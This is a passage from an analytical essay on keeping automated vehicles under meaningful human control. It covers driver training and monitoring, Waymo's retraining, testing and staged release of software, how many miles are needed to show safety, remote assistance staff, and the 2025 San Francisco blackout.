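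Calvert and colleagues write that drivers who read the manual took almost ten times as long to pay full attention as those who took a short course. The published averages suggest a smaller effect. The manual readers took about three times as long to first glance, and the figures that seem to measure how long drivers went on dividing their attention differ by a factor of about six (11.2 seconds against 1.8). That is still a large benefit from a short course, and it suggests that the usual practice of just leaving a manual in the car is a poor way to prepare drivers.

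The course gave drivers a routine to follow when the car asks for help. Such a routine is easy to teach, but the examiners doubted that most people could learn to stay alert for an hour when nothing happens. Examiners spend the day watching someone else drive, ready to intervene, and they found this very demanding even after extensive training. All eleven agreed that having drivers monitor an automated system should not be a goal, and they recommended abolishing Levels 3 and 4.

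The examiners' argument is better than their recommendation, because they would have kept Level 2, the level on SAE's scale that requires constant monitoring. Their views also come from a single two-hour discussion in 2018, which the researchers reconstructed from minutes and memory. Still, the 2025 field studies support the examiners' main point by finding that ordinary drivers stop watching within weeks.

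The examiners could not agree on how drivers should learn instead. Some favoured repeated exposure, arguing that nobody can explain in advance how an opaque system will decide. Others wanted thorough lessons before drivers ran into trouble. The drawback of learning by exposure, as Santoni de Sio and colleagues point out, is that somebody has to be responsible for the car while its driver is still inexperienced. A combination seems best, with lessons on situations drivers will rarely meet and practice for the rest. General Motors has applied for a patent on a system that would coach drivers on the road, and such a system might also stage harmless takeovers on quiet stretches of road.

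Little of this has reached the licensing system. Berends noted in a 2020 presentation that the driving test did not cover driver assistance, although the driver is legally responsible for using it properly. *Introducing ADAS Evaluation Into a Driving Exam*, a Delft thesis, offers Dutch examiners a method for assessing the use of driver assistance in the practical test. A better test would reach new drivers but not most buyers of new cars, who passed theirs long ago.

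### What driver monitoring can and cannot repair

Manufacturers also change the driver's role deliberately when they install driver monitoring, which, unlike a lesson, continues on every trip. In the month-long Tesla study, drivers adapted closely to the reminders, and Mueller and colleagues conclude from this that robust safeguards can shape safer behaviour. If drivers learn exactly how long they may look away, designers can get them to look back sooner by shortening the time allowed.

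The Williston crash showed that force on the steering wheel is the wrong measure of a driver's attention. UN Regulation No. 171, which has applied to new approvals of driver-assistance systems since 2024, requires manufacturers to track the driver's gaze, with head position as a fallback, and to warn drivers who look away for more than five seconds. This is a clear improvement, but a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 140 metres in that time, and a driver who has noticed the limit can look away for four seconds, glance up and look away again without triggering a warning. Designers can prevent this by adding up the glances away over a longer period.

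A camera cannot detect whether a driver who faces the road is thinking about it, or whether she wrongly believes that the car will stop for anything. Monitoring can prompt her to look back at the road, but it cannot correct a false belief about the software or give her more time to react once the software has failed. It works best together with training, which can help correct such beliefs, and with limits on where the automation can be switched on.

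### What drivers notice after an update

Drivers notice some of what an over-the-air update changes. *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of the Tesla interviews, quotes an owner who remembered that almost every automatic lane change had once been unsafe, often because the car cut someone off. After software improvements, the owner rated the feature "just about as safe as I am".

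This owner had plenty of evidence, because a car changes lanes many times on a long trip. But if an update changes how the car responds to something rare, such as a lorry lying on its side, hardly any owner will have seen the old behaviour or will see the new one. So drivers are likely to notice that the car has improved in general, but miss the particular situations where it hasn't improved or has got worse.

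Feeling safe is also a poor guide. Suryana and colleagues found 26 passages in which drivers described feeling safe about the car's braking, and in seven of them the car had not braked as the driver wanted. Two of these drivers said they felt safe because they could step in quickly. Their confidence rested partly on their readiness to intervene, which tends to decline as the software improves.

In the interviews, drivers generally described themselves as more alert with FSD Beta, which they trusted less, than with the more familiar Autopilot. The roads may explain some of the difference, since FSD Beta handled city streets and people mostly relaxed with Autopilot on motorways. But if drivers watch because they expect mistakes, an update that removes most of the mistakes also removes most of their reason to watch. In a proposition accompanying the thesis *Operationalising Meaningful Human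 Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana (2026) claims that the only way to keep operators feeling responsible is to ensure that they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. "Only" is probably too strong, because several Autopilot users felt fully responsible while they admired the view. The claim is more convincing when applied to attention, but designers can hardly leave a car dangerous so that its driver stays alert.

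Driver training can be updated along with the car. Berends observed in 2020 that regulators had not set up their oversight for changes during a vehicle's lifetime. Dutch drivers must now complete a tutorial and quiz before using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), but these deal with the system's introduction. A manufacturer could require the same for every update that changes steering, braking or the conditions for using them, and keep the new function off until the driver has learned what it does and where it still fails. The results for manual readers in the Nottingham simulator suggest that a page of release notes is unlikely to be enough.

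### The moral crumple zone

Santoni de Sio and colleagues explain that when a driver's ability, control and responsibility no longer match, she ends up blamed, and perhaps held liable, for something she could not control. Elish calls this position the "moral crumple zone".

She can gradually move into this position as her attention declines and the software changes, even if the rules stay the same. The agreement she accepted on the screen still makes her responsible for everything.

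Many drivers accept that they are responsible if the car crashes. One interviewee said that the fault would be the driver's and not Tesla's, and another expected to lose in court after blaming Autopilot. Suryana and colleagues count such statements towards the tracing condition because they treat the driver as the accountable person, as Tesla's instructions do. Their test of whether Tesla's division of responsibility works therefore relies on that same division. A driver who accepts the blame meets one half of the tracing condition, but accepting it doesn't make her brake any faster. Other people tend to blame the driver too. In several studies cited by Suryana and colleagues, people held drivers disproportionately accountable for collisions, even when the system's limits had left them little chance to respond.

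A driver who props a photograph in front of the monitoring camera and goes to sleep is not in a moral crumple zone. He is responsible for a resulting crash because of that choice, as a drunk driver would be. In judging blame, it is fairer for an investigator to ask whether an ordinary driver, properly informed and trying to do her job, would have prevented the crash. If such drivers need ten seconds to respond and the car left four, they would not have prevented it, regardless of the instructions in the manual.

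Training and monitoring can give a driver knowledge and attention she would otherwise lack, but they also produce records that a manufacturer can use against her. It can cite a passed quiz to argue that she knew the risks, or a camera log to argue that she ignored them. The same logs exist for every other driver of that model. If most of them look away just as often after a month, the design probably explains her inattention better than any personal failing does.

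## How driving software is changed and tested after sale

Calvert and colleagues assume that the driver and the driving software can both "learn-on-the-go". Drivers do, and may get better or worse as a result. If software did the same, two cars of one model would come to behave differently after sale, and neither would match the car the manufacturer tested. Waymo says it updates its driverless taxis centrally instead. Engineers use experience collected by the cars to build a new version of the software, which the company tests before sending it to the fleet.

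Waymo has published a good deal about this process, though these are the company's descriptions of its own work. In *Safe to Deploy* (2025), it says that no other company in the field had shared as much detail about its safety reviews. Waymo operates its own taxis, so it can take them off the road more easily than a carmaker whose customers own the cars.

### From a hard stop to a new version

Suppose a driverless taxi reaches motorway roadworks like those in the earlier example. It follows the old white lines instead of the new yellow ones, heads towards the closed lane, and brakes hard just before the cones. Nobody is hurt and the passenger doesn't complain.

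To correct a driving fault, a developer first has to find it among millions of miles of driving. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a program, the Critic, that searches driving logs for poor behaviour. Waymo then generates better versions of the same event, perhaps with the taxi changing lanes earlier, and trains the driving model on them. It tests the retrained model in simulation, where the Critic checks that the fault is gone. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), reports from riders and local communities also help identify faults, and automatic tools label the relevant data before retraining.

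A fault is hard to fix if engineers cannot reproduce it or have no record of it. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who develop or test automated driving at nine companies. One described critical failures that appeared only occasionally and would not recur under the same conditions. Another had trouble getting complete logs from vehicles in other regions. The sample is small, and the researchers recruited most participants through their own contacts.

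She could also fix the roadworks fault by writing a rule that yellow lines override white ones. Other engineers can read such a rule and remove it if it causes trouble, but it won't help at a site with cones and no yellow lines. Retraining may teach the car to handle roadworks more generally, including at sites nobody thought to describe, but it may also change unrelated behaviour.

Waymo builds the driver, the simulator and the Critic from the same underlying model. It presents this as a strength because improving the model can help all three, but all three may also share its flaws. If the model represents painted-over lines poorly, the taxi may follow the wrong ones, the simulator may draw them badly and the Critic may not flag either error. Waymo warns that without a good Critic the driver risks "grading its own homework". Complaints, crash reports and human reviewers are valuable partly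 because they don't depend on the shared model.

### Where the learning happens

Waymo first trains models that are too large to run on a car, then uses these "teacher" models to train the smaller "student" models that drive its taxis. Waymo describes no learning on the car itself. Such learning would make little sense under its approval process, because the company approves one specified configuration of hardware and software at a time. The taxi that braked at the cones will therefore probably do the same tomorrow, as will every other taxi with that version.

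A few things change between software releases. Waymo updates its maps continuously, so a taxi may avoid a closed lane the next day simply because the map now includes the closure. The coaching system that General Motors sought to patent would adjust the car's actions to how well its driver was doing, which is closer to the self-learning that Calvert and colleagues had in mind. They thought that full control of a car's movement through self-learning was still very far off. Learned models now plan the paths of Waymo's taxis on public roads, but Waymo trains them before deployment.

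This makes the line between implicit and explicit updating harder to draw. Calvert and colleagues count software that learns from experience as implicit proximal updating, and the experience may come from other vehicles through wireless communication or updates. But a software update is also their main example of explicit distal updating. For a system like Waymo's, it is clearer to call the experience proximal, since it comes from driving, and the change distal, since a company makes it from outside and decides when to release it.

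Central learning is better for human control than learning on board each car. Matthias worried about machines that change during use, before anyone can examine them. With central releases, engineers can test a fixed version and identifiable people approve it, which gives investigators a starting point for finding who is responsible. However, one mistake can reach the whole fleet, while a mistake that one car learned by itself would stay in that car.

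"Explicit" also describes only part of what a release does. Retraining the software to fix the roadworks fault can also reduce the room that the car gives cyclists, a change the engineers don't intend and may not know about. By Calvert and colleagues' definitions, this side effect is implicit distal updating, which their diagram leaves out. Designers can expect some of it in almost every release of learned software, and they do much of their testing to find it.

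### When one change can alter everything

Early automated vehicles used many separate models, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for telling when a light turned green. An engineer who retrained the traffic-light model could be confident that pedestrian detection had not changed, even if other parts of the car now responded differently to lights. In a pure end-to-end system, a single neural network takes in camera images and outputs steering commands. Its behaviour in every situation depends on a shared set of numerical parameters, so training that adjusts them for roadworks can also change how the car responds to a cyclist or a level crossing.

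Waymo found that a large collection of separate models became impossible to maintain, and it has moved to fewer, larger ones. It does not use pure end-to-end driving, arguing that such a system's decisions are hard to understand. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Thirumalai, a Waymo executive, points out that even the best AI models still hallucinate and that a car has no refresh button. He was talking about his competitors, which is a reason for some caution.

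Waymo's system resembles theirs in that its training can adjust all the parts together, from perception to driving, so a retrained version could change in places that nobody was working on. Unlike theirs, Waymo's model also produces objects and road features in a structured form that other software can check. A separate program on the car then checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks any path that breaks a limit or risks a collision.

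This safeguard can stop many bad decisions regardless of which update caused them. But the checking program also uses AI, so engineers have to retest it when they change it. If it receives the same wrong picture of the lane as the driving model, it may approve the path towards the cones.

### Training goals and human reasons

Calvert and colleagues worry that developers train software for goals much narrower than human reasons, such as detecting objects with a minimum accuracy. A system can then meet its goal and still do something that no person would want. They mention cars that misidentified a crossing lorry or a tunnel. Each component may have processed a distorted input as it was trained to, but the result was not sensible driving. They propose carrying human reasons through the whole chain of components and building in a check against a basic set of those reasons.

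Developers have made some progress in this direction. Waymo's Critic assesses safety, compliance with traffic law, and how comfortable the braking feels. Its on-board checking program resembles the built-in check that the chapter recommends. End-to-end training helps with the first part of the remedy, because it can adjust perception according to how well the car drives instead of how many objects it labels correctly. However, it also makes the reasons for the car's behavior harder for engineers to find and correct.

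A broader score still only approximates the reason behind it. Suppose that, after the event at the roadworks, the engineers start penalising hard braking. The taxi can improve its score by recognising the closure sooner, or by braking more gently for everything, including a child. Only the first serves the reason for the penalty. The engineers need other measures to tell the two apart, such as how often the taxi hits a pedestrian in simulation.

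### Looking for what got worse

Regression testing checks whether a change has damaged something that used to work. The simplest method is to rerun every old test on the new version, but simulated drives take a long time and often need costly hardware. *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (2025), which describes a contest for software that picks such tests, adds that simulators can give different results from one run to the next. Engineers therefore select the tests relevant to a change, drop redundant ones and decide which to run first. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (2026) addresses how to select and order tests for wireless updates.

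Choosing which tests to run is easier for an edited rule than for a retrained model. An engineer can trace which parts of the program use a rule about yellow lines, for example. She can't trace the effects of retraining in the same way, so a test about cyclists at night could be as relevant as one about cones.

Another approach is to search for situations in which the two versions behave differently. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) does this using relations that should hold between two similar scenes. For example, a car approaching a pedestrian should slow down more if visibility gets worse. The method runs both versions in clear and poor visibility, measures how far each departs from the expected reduction in speed, and searches for the scenes where the departures differ most. This saves testers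 from specifying the correct speed for each scene. They must still devise the relations, and the search cannot find a decline in behaviour that no relation covers.

The kind of simulation also matters. In open-loop simulation, engineers replay recorded traffic, and the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. If the new version changes lanes earlier than the old one did, a recorded car may drive through it. In closed-loop simulation, the surrounding traffic reacts to the software's driving. Waymo (2026) has introduced a generative model that produces artificial camera and laser-sensor images for closed-loop simulation, and reports that its software drives billions of miles in virtual worlds.

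Simulated miles are only as good as the simulator. Waabi, another developer, reports a 99.7% "realism score" from its own method of pairing simulated and real drives, according to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), which found that other companies do not share similar measurements. The score does not show whether the remaining 0.3% consists of harmless details or important ones, such as faded lane markings in low sun. Song and colleagues' interviewees judged a simulator by its purpose. A simulator good enough for testing how a car plans a lane change may be useless for testing whether the car can detect lane markings.

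They also reported that a model can behave differently once engineers have compressed it to fit the car's computer. Testing the large version therefore doesn't replace testing the version customers get. Companies repeat their simulations after compression, then test the software on the vehicle's own hardware, on closed tracks and on public roads.

### Release in stages

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, by Waymo employees Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), sets out twelve criteria for approving a software release. Some concern the company's procedures, including cybersecurity and whether engineers have resolved known bugs. For the others, which concern driving, engineers compare the new version's predicted collision rate with a human benchmark and with earlier releases, test how well it avoids collisions that other road users initiate, and examine how it behaves near pedestrians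 and cyclists. They also count improper stops, so that a version cannot pass by stopping when it should keep moving.

The specialist in charge of each method writes a report. A committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. They combine the criteria by judgement, without a formula, and no criterion automatically outranks the rest. But a single event has been enough to block or restrict a deployment.

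The Board also decides how to carry out the release. It can exclude driving in dense fog, start with part of the fleet, cap the total mileage, or allow more miles in one city than in another. An engineer in Song and colleagues' study described a similar practice, with a mileage target for each stage. These limits act as a buffer, in the sense used in operational process design, because they reduce the harm from any mismatch that testing missed.

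After release, a monitoring team compares the taxis' performance with the predictions on which the approval was based. The team can have all or part of the service suspended. The developer could also restore the previous version, but that version still has the roadworks fault. If the new version has begun to stop for shadows, the company must choose between two known faults or keep the cars off motorways until a third version is ready.

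Operational process design has no step for checking an update before it reaches the car. Waymo's review provides one, but everyone who decides whether to approve an update works for Waymo, and Favarò and colleagues publish none of the numerical targets. Outsiders can therefore see what the company measures but not what results would lead it to reject an update.

### How many miles a version needs

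The most direct evidence of safety would be for the new version to drive a long way without killing anyone. If deaths happen independently at a constant rate of *r* per mile, the chance of none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below *r*, the car must drive far enough that a rate of *r* would have produced a clean record only 5% of the time:

e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *n* = ln(20)/*r* ≈ 3/*r*

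The US government estimates 1.02 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles for the first half of 2026, according to Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*. Three divided by that rate is about 294 million miles. The distance is about 272 million miles at the full-year 2025 rate of 1.10, reported in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026).

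A single death raises the required mileage from 294 million miles to about 465 million, and a good system can easily have one. A version twice as safe as the US average would have only a 22% chance of completing 294 million miles without a death, and a version ten times as safe would have a 74% chance.

Frequent updates make this much harder. A fleet that drives five million miles a week needs 59 weeks to cover the distance. If the company releases a new version every six weeks, the fleet drives 30 million miles on each version.

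| Miles by one version without a death | Death rates it rules out at 95% confidence, per 100 million miles | Compared with the US average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Above 300 | About 290 times as high |
| 30 million | Above 10 | About 10 times as high |
| 100 million | Above 3 | About 3 times as high |
| 294 million | Above 1.02 | The same |

A staged release can therefore catch a version that is far worse, but not one that is twice as likely to kill someone as the version before it. Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver by August 2026, but that total covers many versions of the software.

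The US average is also an imperfect standard, because it includes drunk drivers, old cars and rural roads, while a taxi may work mostly in cities. Favarò and colleagues adjust their human benchmark for such differences. They also predict collisions at several levels of severity. Minor crashes are far more common than deaths, so a company can measure them sooner. For an event that happens once every million miles, three million miles without one are enough evidence of a lower rate. But an update can change the ratio of minor to fatal crashes. It might prevent many bumps in car parks but introduce a rare, deadly error at motorway speed.

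### What carries over to the next version

If evidence from earlier software releases didn't count, no frequently updated vehicle could show a low death rate from its driving record. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) comes close to ruling out such evidence. Under its rules, testing supports a reliability claim only for the software version tested, and reusing data from earlier versions is probably infeasible for machine-learned components, because nobody can explain what changed inside them.

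In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted models of software improvement to 51 months of Waymo's road tests, tracking how often human drivers had to take over as the company kept updating the software. Such a trend is useful for judging a development programme, but it cannot show that a particular release is safe, because the next version may not follow the trend.

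They also used what assessors know before road testing starts. Salako and Muhammad (2026) explain in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that later work extends this to updates. An assessor may count the old version's safe miles towards the new one if she has reason to believe that the change was an improvement, and how much they count depends on how strongly she believes it. For example, she may be 90% sure that the new version is no worse, and cautiously treat any worse version as unsafe. Even a perfect record for the old version then gives her at most 90% confidence in the new one, and the rest has to come from the regression tests.

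Salako and Muhammad also describe "confidence bootstrapping", in which the assessor asks only whether the fleet is likely to get through the next limited stretch of driving without a failure. If it does, she has more evidence and can allow a longer stretch. This gives staged release a statistical basis and suits frequent updates better than requiring 294 million miles in advance. The public still carries some risk during the early stages, so these should be short.

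Old records also have to contain enough detail. Salako and Muhammad give the example of a program that decides whether to override a planned manoeuvre. In 50,000 decisions, it makes two needless interventions and misses two real dangers. A log that recorded only "four errors" would look the same if the program had missed four dangers. They show that conclusions from such coarse data can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to be cautious. Error totals can also mislead when versions are compared, because an update could replace needless braking with missed hazards and leave the total unchanged.

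When a driving system changes, it is sensible to reuse the earlier test evidence that still applies and replace the rest. Favarò and colleagues use data from earlier configurations that remain relevant to the new one's behaviour. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) similarly recommends that, after retraining or a change of sensor, developers should work out which comparisons between simulated and real driving still hold and repeat the others. It also calls for research into methods for doing this, which suggests that companies currently rely a good deal on their engineers' judgement. A narrow operational design domain makes that judgement easier. BMW's first Level 3 system, the subject of *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), works only in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres an hour, so an update to it can go wrong in fewer ways than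 an update to a taxi that drives all over a city.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In Waymo's *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, it includes an explanation of the system, the methods engineers used to develop it, the measures they chose and the test results. The argument usually starts from a broad claim and divides it into narrower ones. For example, the claim "this taxi is safe enough for these motorways" might depend on the claim "it stays out of closed lanes", which depends on simulations and road tests of a particular version of the software.

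The hard stop at the cones is evidence against the narrower claim, or what safety engineers call a defeater. They have to answer it by changing the car, restricting where it drives or correcting the argument. In a similar real case, InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* reports a recall because the taxis could drive into closed construction lanes.

A company can keep its safety case current by linking each piece of evidence to a software version and reviewing the links at every release, which is thorough but slow. Waymo relies more on an argument about its process. Its safety case is meant to show that each new release will be acceptably safe if the company applies its review consistently, so the main argument can stay the same while the software changes. This is practical for a company with frequent releases, but it depends heavily on the review's predictions, so Waymo compares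 them with what happens on the road. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) describes how this monitoring leads Waymo to refine both the system and the process.

When a company writes its own safety case, others need to critique it. Waymo assigns this to certified safety experts who did not develop the review, and another internal reviewer checks for bias. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes an approach in which the manufacturer also submits its safety case to the type-approval authority, which decides whether the vehicle may go on the road. Neither arrangement settles how safe is safe enough. One of Song and colleagues' interviewees, who uses safety cases at work, said this question remains difficult to resolve and may involve ethical, legal and organisational judgement.

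For a car with driver assistance, the safety case must also include claims about the person supervising it. One claim might be that drivers look back at the road within a few seconds, based on tests with people new to the system. That evidence can go out of date without a software release, because drivers become less attentive after a few weeks. A manufacturer that reviews its safety case only when the software changes would miss this change in drivers.

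## Control by remote staff and by road infrastructure

A driverless taxi still depends on office staff to respond to its requests for help and on other workers to maintain the traffic lights, road markings and signs along its route, although it has no supervising driver whose attention can fade. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo taxis sent so many requests for help at once that the office staff could not keep up.

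### Driving, assisting and monitoring from a distance

A remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates a vehicle over a data link. This is operational control in the narrow sense, and it requires up-to-date pictures and a car that responds promptly. A remote assistant only gives the software information or advice, such as whether a lane is closed, and the software decides how to steer and brake. Fleet monitors oversee the whole service. They might notice that 50 cars have stopped in one district and call the rest back to the depot, without knowing much about any single junction.

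In practice, the jobs of advising a vehicle remotely and driving it remotely overlap. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, told US Senator Edward Markey that its staff can advise a lorry but cannot drive it. Tesla wrote in its reply to Markey that staff may take direct control as a last resort, once the car has slowed to 2 miles an hour or less, and may then drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but had used it only in training as of February 2026.

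Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers, whatever companies call them. This stretches the term, since most of these staff cannot brake the car. His stronger argument is that what matters is whether the car and its assistant are acceptably safe together. After a Waymo taxi hit a student on foot, causing minor injuries, a remote agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The agent had no operational control, but the car moved because of those directions.

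### One request for help

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo taxi in Austin, Texas, stopped near a school bus that was picking up children. The NTSB's account of what followed shows how a request works.

The software sends a request to remote staff when a scene is ambiguous. Waymo's cars may send one even when the software's confidence is high enough to proceed. In one case, the request was to confirm whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals.

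Waymo's system then assigns the request to an agent who is free and certified for that type of question. What the agent sees varies by company. At Motional, another robotaxi developer, the agent sees the car's proposed plan and views from its exterior cameras and sensors, but nothing from inside the cabin. The agent can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area. Waymo's agents do tasks ranging from checking whether a cabin is clean to drawing a path around an obstacle.

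The car keeps control while it waits for the remote agent's answer, and can reject or delay what the agent suggests. In one Waymo example, a car delays following a suggested path because a cyclist is about to cross it. Waymo told Senator Markey that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before anyone answers. If nobody answers an Aurora lorry, it is supposed to make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the motorway.

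An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the taxi in Austin set off and passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, one of them before the agent replied.

Operators assure the public that their software will ignore dangerous advice. This is plausible when an agent draws a path through a cyclist, because the car can detect the cyclist, but less plausible when the car requests a fact that it cannot establish itself. The taxi had stopped correctly, but the wrong answer removed its reason for waiting. In terms of the tracking condition, it was then responding to a person's answer rather than to the children's safety.

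An assistant doesn't have to watch an uneventful road for hours, as a supervising driver does, but she hasn't seen what led up to each scene. A driver who had followed the bus for a minute would have seen its lights start flashing, whereas the assistant has a few seconds to work out what she is looking at.

### Delay, staffing and location

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, compares seven companies, based on their letters and later correspondence. The delays below are for information sent one way between the vehicle and the staff.

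| Company | Location of remote staff | One-way delay in milliseconds | Can staff drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 (US), 250 (Philippines) | No, apart from the unused 2 mph tool |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not disclosed | Yes, at up to 10 mph |
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140, at worst 500 | No |
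| Motional | Nevada | 300 to staff, 80 back | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 | No |
| Zoox | United States | At worst 333 | No |

Markey's office considers these delays a safety risk and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. At Tesla's maximum of 10 miles an hour, a car travels about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, which could matter beside a pedestrian. For a stationary car waiting for an answer, a quarter of a second hardly matters compared with the wait for a free agent. Waymo says only that the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds".

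In *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo reported about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per agent. That ratio may be out of date, because a recall in November 2026 covered all 4,488 of the company's vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff intervene, so outsiders cannot tell whether 43 vehicles per agent is too many.

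The number and kind of requests also change with the software. Waymo reports fewer requests for help per mile than before. At Motional, unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by March 2026, after the cars had become better at changing lanes. An agent trained on the 2022 mix of requests would now mostly handle kinds that were rare in her training.

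About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, and they need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. Markey's office calls this an unprecedented safety risk. It also asks whether the agent in the school bus case had an American licence, but that agent was in Michigan. The case shows that moving the work to the United States would not prevent every such mistake, though one case can't show that location is unimportant. Waymo reserves its most complex tasks, such as handling collisions and dealing with the police, for a team based entirely in the United States.

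Remote staff at Aurora work 12-hour shifts, while those at May Mobility work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked.

### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but they sometimes sent a request for a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to go. The times below come from Waymo (2026), a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, and from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

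| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From noon | Traffic lights begin to fail |
| 2.20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo taxi that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts calling some cars back because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5.14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a stalled taxi delays it by 40 minutes |
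| 5.55 pm | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives most reports of stopped vehicles |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. In over 96% of these cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff or emergency crews had to retrieve the car in the remaining cases, which numbered at least 63 according to the county transportation authority (SFCTA).

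Waymo points out that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. It also reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. These two figures don't give a success rate, because a car that blocked a junction for five minutes and then crossed it could appear in both.

An example with invented but plausible numbers shows how quickly such a backlog can form. Suppose 70 agents each need 20 seconds per request, so they can answer 210 a minute. If 840 cars each ask for help once every two minutes of driving, they generate 420 requests a minute, twice what the agents can handle. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue stops growing once each car waits about two minutes for every two minutes it drives. If the cars asked half as often, the same agents could just about keep up. Unlike the agents in this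 example, the real ones were also serving other cities.

Normally, one agent can serve many cars because they need help at different times, but a power cut makes them all need help at once. Cars waiting in the road also hold up other cars, and Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar writing for Stanford CIS, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Agents may then have to free vehicles in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each request separately.

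The city's dispatchers waited in a second queue, for Waymo's emergency services hotline. They made 31 calls totaling two hours and 36 minutes, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The mayor eventually contacted the company directly. SFMTA found 42 incidents involving automated vehicles that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and believes its staff were too busy to record many others.

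Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) suggests that lost contact with remote staff might have contributed to the delays, because the outage also knocked out mobile phone networks. Waymo attributes the delays to the volume of requests and doesn't mention lost connections. Its explanation fits the timing, since the delays came several hours into the outage, when requests surged.

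Philip Koopman, quoted by Fortune (2025), called the event an "operational management failure" and said it did not appear to be a failure of the cars' software. This is only partly right, because the software included the rule that made cars ask for confirmation. Waymo had adopted the rule out of caution during its early deployment, when the fleet was small and the rule worked as a safety buffer. Nobody had weakened the rule since then, but the fleet had grown, and with hundreds of cars in one blackout the rule helped cause congestion.

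A 2025 audit by the certification company TÜV SÜD had not prevented this. The audit covered Waymo's remote assistance, including its training, and found that it followed the industry's recommended practice.

### The fix and later stoppages

Waymo made two main changes. It now alerts staff when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase, so they can act sooner. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and lets them cross junctions with fewer requests. The company told a city hearing in March 2026 that it had also given its emergency hotline staff more training and begun ranking problems by urgency.

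Fewer requests should shorten the queue, but the cars now cross more junctions where the traffic lights are out without a person's confirmation. This is probably worthwhile if the confirmations rarely changed what the cars did. Waymo could show this by publishing how often agents correctly told a car to wait. At the hearing, it declined to disclose how long its vehicles had obstructed traffic or when it would have more staff.

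At a state conference on 9 January, Waymo also refused to give the number of stops, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) described. It released the figure voluntarily three weeks later.

Similar incidents occurred in 2026 in other fleets and from other causes. Reuters (2026) reported that a "system failure" stopped at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis in Wuhan, China, on 31 March. Passengers were stranded for hours, according to Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, and videos showed other vehicles rear-ending stopped cars. Over the Fourth of July holiday, Waymo taxis in San Francisco ran out of charge and blocked traffic, according to *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026). In November, Waymo paused its service there after cars got stuck on flooded streets, according to *Waymo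 pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026).

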